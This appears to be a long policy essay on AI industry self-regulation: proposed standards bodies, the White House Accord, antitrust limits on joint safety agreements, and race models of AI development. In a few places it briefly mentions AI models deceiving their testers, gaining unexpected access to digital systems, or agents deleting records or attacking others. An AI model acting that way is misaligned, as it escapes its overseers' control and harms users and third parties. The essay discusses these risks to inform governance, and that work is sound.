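Google proposed a FINRA for AI in June 2026. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor.

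Supporters argue that a private body can hire experts a government agency can't. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let a civil servant earn. A private body could also update its tests faster than an agency could write regulations. To limit capture by the industry, Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a levy on computing power to replace direct payments from developers. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. This rule might produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the industry governors block any candidate who seems too strict.

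Hoefer supports the model with more reservations. He thinks the small number of laboratories makes capture a serious danger, so the members shouldn't decide who has to join. He would also let a compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more thorough criticism. When Congress set up the system in the 1930s, it intended the exchanges to lead and the SEC to intervene rarely. The exchanges' failures led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, and the private bodies have steadily become more like government offices. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions off the market would face the same pressure to become more like a government office. Courts also limit how much coercive power Congress can give a private organisation, so the body would need close federal supervision, which could make it as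 slow as the agency it was supposed to improve on.

Cato instead proposes several specialised private evaluators, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biology, each under the agency that already handles that risk. Federal agencies would keep the power to punish. This would limit the damage if one evaluator were careless or captured. But a frontier model is general-purpose, so each release would need approval from several bodies, and they could all miss a danger that fits none of their subjects. Cato suggests that a federal centre handle questions that span several subjects, which would help if the centre had enough staff.

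Nguyen and colleagues worry most about industry funding. They compare industry-funded evaluators with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

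*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an authority that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, but the authority's enforcement powers are undefined. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The last confirmed development is the September plan, and none of the companies has confirmed a launch.

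Without federal oversight, the authority would lack FINRA's power over its members. No law would force a developer to join, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave, so most of the deterrence would be lost. Cato's constitutional objection would largely no longer apply, because a voluntary club exercises no government power. The plan as reported looks more like Responsible Care with better auditors than like FINRA.

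The authority could still do some good. If it certified auditors, it could also assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. It could make expulsion costly if insurers or large customers insisted on membership. Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from developers that meet federally approved standards, which it could start doing before Congress passes a law. (Whether rivals may lawfully agree on common release standards is a question for competition law.)

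### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far settled for a voluntary agreement, generally known as the White House Accord. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point plan on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

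On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will monitor whether models gain access to digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

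The dates are an improvement, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the Accord as nonbinding. The companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, and the reviewing committees belong to the companies' own boards. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its commitments under the Accord, so a company can apparently meet some of its commitments with a pilot whose scope it negotiated. The White House has announced no penalty for a missed deadline, and nobody has explained what happens if an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work.

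## What competition law allows firms to agree

Even a group that wants strong penalties may not be free to adopt them, because a common rule among competitors can break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute from 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that covers most business contracts, so the Supreme Court limits the ban to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so Anthropic can delay a model on its own, but it might break the law by agreeing with OpenAI that both will delay.

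### How American courts judge an agreement

Courts condemn some agreements without asking what effect they had. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output among these "per se" violations. Good motives don't excuse them. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid more, although they argued that better pay would mean a better defence for poor clients.

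For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff first has to prove that the agreement harmed competition. The firms then have to show a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved it. The choice of test often decides the case. Michael Carrier's *The Rule of Reason* (2009) found that 97 per cent of the rule-of-reason cases that courts decided between 1999 and 2009 failed at the first step.

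Safety is an awkward justification under either test. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI firms can still argue that a safety rule gives customers a better product. They would have more trouble justifying a rule because it protects people who aren't customers, such as the patients in the hospital example, since that protection isn't a benefit to competition. This gap is serious because the worst AI accidents could mostly hurt such people.

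Firms have more freedom to agree on restrictions for a product they build together. A, B and C make one model that none of them could have made alone, so a cap on its session length restricts only their joint product. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. Eleven states and the District of Columbia want federal guidance to define the term strictly, as a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. A court would be much more suspicious if three rivals agreed to cap sessions on three separate models, because they would have no joint product to justify the cap.

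A firm that loses a private US antitrust case pays three times the damage. Suppose three rivals delay their models together and a court finds that this cost customers $500 million. The firms would owe $1.5 billion, and the customers could collect all of it from one of them. That firm couldn't make the others share the bill, because the Supreme Court declined in 1981 to create a right to contribution. Private claims can be far larger than official fines. In 2020, the European Commission fined buyers of ethylene €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. By mid-2026, sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*.

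### Four kinds of agreement

The table lists four agreements that frontier developers might make, from the least to the most risky.

| Agreement | Harm alleged | Justification | Design that lowers the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing technical threat information | Firms learn one another's plans and compete less | Each can repair a flaw before attackers use it | Share attack methods and repairs, not prices, customers or launch dates |
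| Setting common tests | Large firms write tests that suit their own models | Results are comparable and firms avoid duplicate work | Open the process to outsiders, publish the reasons and let each firm decide what to do with its results |
| Refusing release below a common standard | Customers lose products and newcomers can't enter | An unsafe model can harm people who never chose to use it | Have an independent body apply a narrow standard, with appeals, or let a government set it |
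| Slowing development together | Customers get fewer and later improvements | Safety research gets time to catch up | Let each firm set its own pace, or have a government impose the delay |

For threat information, the main precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which together enforce federal antitrust law. According to Mondaq, properly designed sharing of technical details, such as an attack's signature, is unlikely to raise concerns under the statement. The Frontier Model Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security fits this well. But a technical report can still reveal commercial plans. For example, C would disclose its launch date if it warned its rivals that an attack works on a model due in March.

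Firms that share information through a third party still risk breaking competition law. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats, a data company, of helping meat processors exchange sensitive information about prices and output, and settled the case on 12 September 2026. In *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons*, Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez (2026) treat the settlement as new guidance for firms that compare themselves with competitors. An AI industry body should therefore remove launch dates and customer names before it passes on a report.

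Common tests are riskier because they can determine which firms can sell. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring helped pack a safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied. The AI Central newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a firm helping to set an AI safety threshold can similarly influence when a competitor's model passes. This influence matters much less if the test only produces information and each developer makes its own release decision.

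Firms that agree not to release a model that fails the test are jointly keeping a product off the market. The same applies to the capability checkpoints that Holland & Knight discusses, under which a model able to attack software at a certain success rate would need safety certificates before further development or release. Such agreements risk an antitrust suit. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had refused to approve its burner and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed even though the association described its tests as safety tests.

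European precedent is more favourable. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient machines, although they held nearly the whole market. Buyers would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. AI developers could argue that an agreement not to release unsafe models similarly prevents harm to others, but they would find it harder to show that customers who have to wait for a model also benefit.

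A joint slowdown is the most legally risky of the four because it looks like a plain agreement to limit output. The Justice Department sued American car makers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, which is an important moral difference, but the form of the agreement is the same. Holland & Knight suggests that firms could instead invest in safety research together while each decides its own timetable.

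A developer that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same could still face a competition case. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude even though the rival had not accepted. A developer that wants to pause should therefore make its offer to the government, or announce a pause that doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

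### Available protection

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and production by requiring courts to judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the firms notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, they also owe only actual damages, not triple damages. In the earlier example, this would reduce the amount owed from $1.5 billion to $500 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is necessary to protect the venture's secrets. A, B and C could therefore register joint work on better refusals, but the act would not protect a promise to slow down their other models. The act also covers bodies that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies that take part.

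Firms can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department handled requests quickly and declined to challenge joint efforts to supply medicines and protective equipment. A letter can reassure a firm's lawyers, but the department may change its position, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue.

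The 2014 statement has the same weakness. It explains how the agencies intend to use their powers, which may persuade a court but doesn't bind it. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators between companies from antitrust law. The exemption helps when the threat is a hacking technique, but less when a model has deceived its testers. The act also has an expiry date, so it is a weak basis for a long-term agreement.

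Firms have less general guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the antitrust agencies' guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies took comments on new guidance from February to May 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement appears to have come out since. The old guidelines would not have helped a coalition of the leading laboratories much, because their main safety zone covered groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and a group that small couldn't slow down the industry.

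Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Each restriction must be indispensable, and the firms must leave real competition in the market. The firms judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue if they are wrong.

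A separate EU regulation from 2023 automatically exempts joint research between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. All partners need full access to the final results, which an open model like the Nemotron Coalition's should provide. Partners lose the exemption if they limit one another's output or forbid unrelated research. European guidelines also treat common technical standards as normally harmless if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. A safety standard meant to be binding would have trouble meeting the last condition.

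### The case against Project Glasswing

The best-developed antitrust argument against an existing AI safety arrangement concerns Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* (spring 2026), Madhavi Singh, an antitrust scholar at Yale, argued that the project could violate section 1 in two ways. More than 40 powerful firms were privately exchanging sensitive information and best practices, which might lead them to compete less. They also had exclusive access to a tool that their rivals needed, which a court could see as a group boycott.

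Singh gives the example of Google, which could secure its browser before its competitors could secure theirs. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, had access that smaller security firms lacked. She also finds it unclear how Anthropic decided which companies maintained "critical" infrastructure. She suspects that developers sometimes exaggerate danger, since OpenAI once held back GPT-2, a much weaker model, and the large-scale harms it feared did not follow.

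Singh's article doesn't seem to have drawn a direct reply, but the boycott argument has a clear weakness. A boycott normally requires competitors to agree to exclude somebody. Anthropic chose the partners, and there is no public evidence that Google or CrowdStrike had a vote. A supplier is generally free to choose its customers, and a court would judge most contracts between them under the rule of reason. Mozilla, which competes with Google's browser, also used the model to repair Firefox, which weakens the browser example. The disadvantage to smaller security firms is more plausible, because they sell the service that Mythos improves.

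The argument about information exchange depends on what the partners share. Software flaws and their fixes seem much like the information described in the 2014 statement. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, has said more generally that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. But the original confidentiality terms made it hard for outsiders to check whether the exchange stayed within those limits.

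Anthropic has since weakened the critique by admitting many more organisations, relaxing the confidentiality terms and releasing Fable 5 to the public. Partners also found thousands of serious flaws, which makes it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing, although Anthropic published that count itself. Partners still got Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so they kept some of their advantage.

Singh's proposed remedy is sensible even if her legal case is uncertain. She wants a business review letter to limit what the partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for. The Justice Department reviews only proposed conduct, so Anthropic would have to ask about the project's next expansion, not what it has already done.

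### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development (see the discussion of commercial competition) and for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, replied that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Business Today. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because talks about threats and tests probably don't need a waiver, while a joint limit on computing power very likely does. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), which is a much larger request than permission to talk.

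Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical of exempting AI companies from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", but stressed that this was his personal opinion (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and untested products. Kanter said AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products.

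Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. The department was also considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Smaller companies fear that the leaders will write rules to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has its own interest because it competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. If a common test costs $20 million per model, a developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.2 per cent of its revenue, while one with $100 million pays 20 per cent. The rule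 could reduce this problem by applying only to models above a capability threshold, and smaller firms could have seats on the body that writes the test. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further than Gomez and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or quick business review letters. One thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies from balancing safety against competition. If that expert is right, guidance could clarify the rules for sharing information, but making a joint slowdown lawful would require an act of Congress.

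Congress has considered a much smaller exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg source who said the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports only an attempt to add it. It is unclear whether the proposal became law. The agencies already regard much of this sharing as legal, so the main benefit would be protection from private lawsuits. The proposal would not cover common release standards or a slowdown.

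### Firms that own parts of one another

Rivals can have a reason to compete less without signing any agreement. AI Central puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent and reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. NVIDIA has invested in both OpenAI and xAI while selling chips to them and to their competitors.

Suppose firm A owns 27 per cent of a rival, D. A new product would earn A $10 million after costs but take $60 million in profit from D. A would launch the product if it had no stake in D, but its share of D's loss would be $16.2 million, so it would hold the product back. The same stake gives A a reason to help D avoid accidents, which would be useful in a safety coalition, but the weaker competition would harm customers.

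Supply contracts can create similar ties. Shishene Jing, a former FTC investigator, points to a $45 billion deal under which SpaceX, which now owns xAI, supplies computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX could learn when Anthropic plans to train a model, threaten it with worse service, or compete with it less hard to avoid losing its best customer. Jing also worries that NVIDIA could favour the developers it has invested in when chips are scarce, but finds no public evidence that it has done so.

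Barnett (2026) sees little reason for antitrust authorities to intervene yet, because developers usually work with several large platforms and the platforms compete with one another. FTC Chairman Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" in August and saw more antitrust risk in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Their view looks right for prices and features today, but it is less reassuring about a safety body whose members invest in one another, because a member may not want to punish a company it partly owns.

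### Penalties that firms may not agree on

Competition law restricts the penalties that would hurt a cheating member most. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had agreed to boycott shops that sold copied designs, and their guild fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the scheme, objecting that a private group had set up its own tribunals to punish violations. The firms argued that copying was wrong, but the Court did not accept this as a defense.

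Competition law sometimes allows a group to expel a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a shop without a hearing. The legal risk would have been greater if the cooperative had controlled something the shop needed to compete. An AI body that offers only useful meetings can therefore expel a member fairly safely, but the threat of expulsion will be a weak deterrent. If insurers and large customers insist on the body's certificate, the threat becomes a strong deterrent, but expelling a member also carries much more legal risk.

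Weaker penalties make cheating more attractive. In the earlier example, the threat of expulsion kept C compliant as long as its discount factor was at least 0.71. If A, B and C were rivals with separate models, the law might allow A and B to respond only by dropping the session cap themselves. C might then gain $2.5 billion a year after they caught it, instead of $1 billion, and its discount factor would have to be at least 0.91 for it to comply.

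A member also can't rely on a court to enforce a fine set by an illegal agreement. Article 101(2) makes such agreements void in the EU, and American courts won't order a firm to carry out an illegal restraint. Competition authorities also reward members who report a cartel. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million in the exhaust case because it revealed the agreement. If a court or agency treated a safety pact as a cartel, the first member to regret joining could report the others and receive the lightest punishment.

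Some penalties remain available: an outside evaluator can publish a failed test, an insurer can decide on its own to raise a developer's premium, and a customer can stop buying. Fines and suspensions are safest when a government agency imposes them under a law that authorizes it to do so. SEC supervision gives FINRA similar legal backing. Developers may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally doesn't forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government.

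## Whether cooperation survives commercial competition

A firm may still break a lawful promise if keeping it would mean losing its place in the market. Researchers have modeled this pressure mathematically, usually as a race between developers. The results differ on whether rivals will hold back, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about the prize, the customers and how much firms can see of one another.

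### A race with one winner

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a less capable team can win by skipping precautions.

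After that, only the winner's safety level matters. Its AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With five fully hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.2, and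 the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team always wins. With a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. A close race is therefore the most dangerous. The table applies the formulas to a few cases.

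| Case | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, the risk of disaster always falls when teams are less hostile to each other, or when capability matters more relative to cutting corners on safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, a result that surprised the researchers.

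Joint governance should help in this model, because a merger reduces the number of teams and shared profits reduce hostility. If a consortium turned five fully hostile teams into two half-hostile ones, the risk of disaster with no information would fall from 80 per cent to zero. Zero risk is unrealistic and results from the model's assumptions that there is one race and one prize, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that precautions always slow a team down. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

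### When rivals have reason to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every firm would prefer that all be careful but each is tempted to cut corners. A firm will be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the probability, in its view, that its rival will be careful too. The firm earns a if both are careful, b if only it is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is.

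Suppose a firm and its rival each earn $4 billion if both are careful and $2 billion if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns nothing and the careless firm earns $5 billion. A firm then always earns more by being careless, however much it trusts its rival. If a careless firm expects to pay $1.5 billion in damages, it earns only $3.5 billion when its rival is careful and $0.5 billion when its rival is careless. Being careful then has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival is careful is above one half. If loyal customers also bring in $250 million for a firm that is careful alone, that probability only needs to be above one third.

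Askell and colleagues identify five things that help firms cooperate, each of which changes one term in the formula: more trust, a larger gain from shared care, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful when others are not, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone is careless. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies could likewise agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else.

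All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. They deliberately analysed a pessimistic case in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They admit that this advantage may not exist, since a later firm can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Without it, firms have much less reason to cut corners.

### Adding customers, liability and repeated releases

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money and reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training. The agencies generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's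 costs and helps it take customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

In the three-firm example, C would therefore have a stronger reason than A to prevent errors that customers notice. A contract could correct this by paying A more for a safer base model. A legal minimum for safety would also help, but in Tsoy's model a strict minimum lowers profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors, not catastrophes.

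*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines launches that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. If firm A waits, firm B will launch with the same risk. Because A faces that risk either way, the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision, and only the prize for being first does. Tan concludes that firms will launch even when they expect to lose on average, and that smaller disasters won't stop them.

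He finds two remedies. Private liability makes the firm that launches worse off than the one that waits, and sharing the prize reduces what a firm loses by coming second. In his model, liability solves the problem once it reaches twice the damage each player would suffer. No company could pay that much after a real catastrophe, so I expect sharing the prize to be more practical for the worst cases. A consortium could write it into its contract.

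*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms risk a shared disaster only when the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. Until a disaster happens, both earn profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's.

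An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm gains by changing only its own behaviour. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can occur in between. Suppose two equally advanced firms would raise their profits by 20 per cent a year at full speed, and safety research moves at half that speed. If the hazard is constant, they do better pacing together than racing together once it exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 20, or 10 per cent a year, though each may still be tempted to race while the other paces.

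Tan's firms ignore the size of the disaster because one launch decides everything and a rival will launch anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm has future profits to protect, and its rival may slow down if it does. The two models also show why transparency can help or hurt. In the one-off race, a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. In the repeated game, a firm that can see a rival speeding up can respond, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay in revealing new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain. Real developers release models again and again, so the repeated game seems closer to their situation, unless they expect one release to settle the contest. (This is the same condition on patience and detection that decides whether a firm stays in a group.)

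There is a little experimental evidence. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Unsafe moves raise the chance that the company loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind in such a race. But that result came from exploratory analysis, and each company's unsafe moves put only that company at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too.

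### How much one firm's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the risk of catastrophe in a race between three laboratories. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they reach it in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47 per cent.

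A laboratory racing two others will delay another month only if doing so lowers its measure of accumulated danger by at least about 8.3 per cent. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from preferring money sooner, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two laboratories, and 7.5 from competing for customers. Under a common rule, only the 0.25 points remain, because no laboratory gains a lead by speeding up.

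If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, the others cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Extra safety work also has a limited effect. If each laboratory uses a quarter of its computing power for safety instead of a twentieth, they race faster and the risk falls only to about 54 per cent. Gan likewise expects the White House Accord to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

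These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces the assumed racing speed. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of these assumptions. With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, the contest explains an average of 44 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and coordination, compared with 65 per cent in the main case.

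### Where safety sells and where it only costs

Competition makes products safer when buyers are harmed by failures, can tell safe products from unsafe ones, and can switch suppliers. A bank, for example, will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its records. In such cases, the firms have little need for an agreement.

Safety measures mostly cost a company money when the harm they prevent would fall on people other than its customers. Firm C's customers gain nothing from a session cap that protects a hospital they have never heard of, and some will leave because of it. The same is true of a month of extra testing, or of controls on a model that the company uses only internally. Even customers who care about safety may be unable to judge it, because they can't inspect a model's training and a rare failure may not show up for years. Askell and colleagues add that developers themselves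 may not know how dangerous a system is.

Suppose a safeguard costs each of three rivals $30 million. If customers will pay each firm $40 million more for it, each will adopt it on its own. If they will pay only $5 million more, each firm loses $25 million by adopting it, even if it prevents $200 million of harm to outsiders. Liability for even a fifth of that harm would make the safeguard worthwhile for the firm. Without liability, a promise to adopt it is the kind that competing firms are most likely to break.

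Some measures protect both customers and outsiders. Better control of an agent, for example, protects the customer's files and makes it harder for the agent to attack other people. Joint rules are least likely to collapse when they start with such measures, but firms can then cite work they would have done anyway as proof of restraint.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies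 scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores partly measure disclosure.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included both.

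METR counted what the policies contain but did not grade them. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The 12 policies scored between 8 and 35 per cent, though the criteria are demanding and a low score doesn't prove that a company behaves recklessly. Most policies did not specify the capability at which the company would pause development. A promise to pause matters most in a race, and a company can hardly break it if the policy doesn't say when it applies.

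Anthropic's published account of how it meets its commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026, lists measures such as outside testing and channels for employees to report concerns, but gives no scores. It is useful as a list of claims for others to check.

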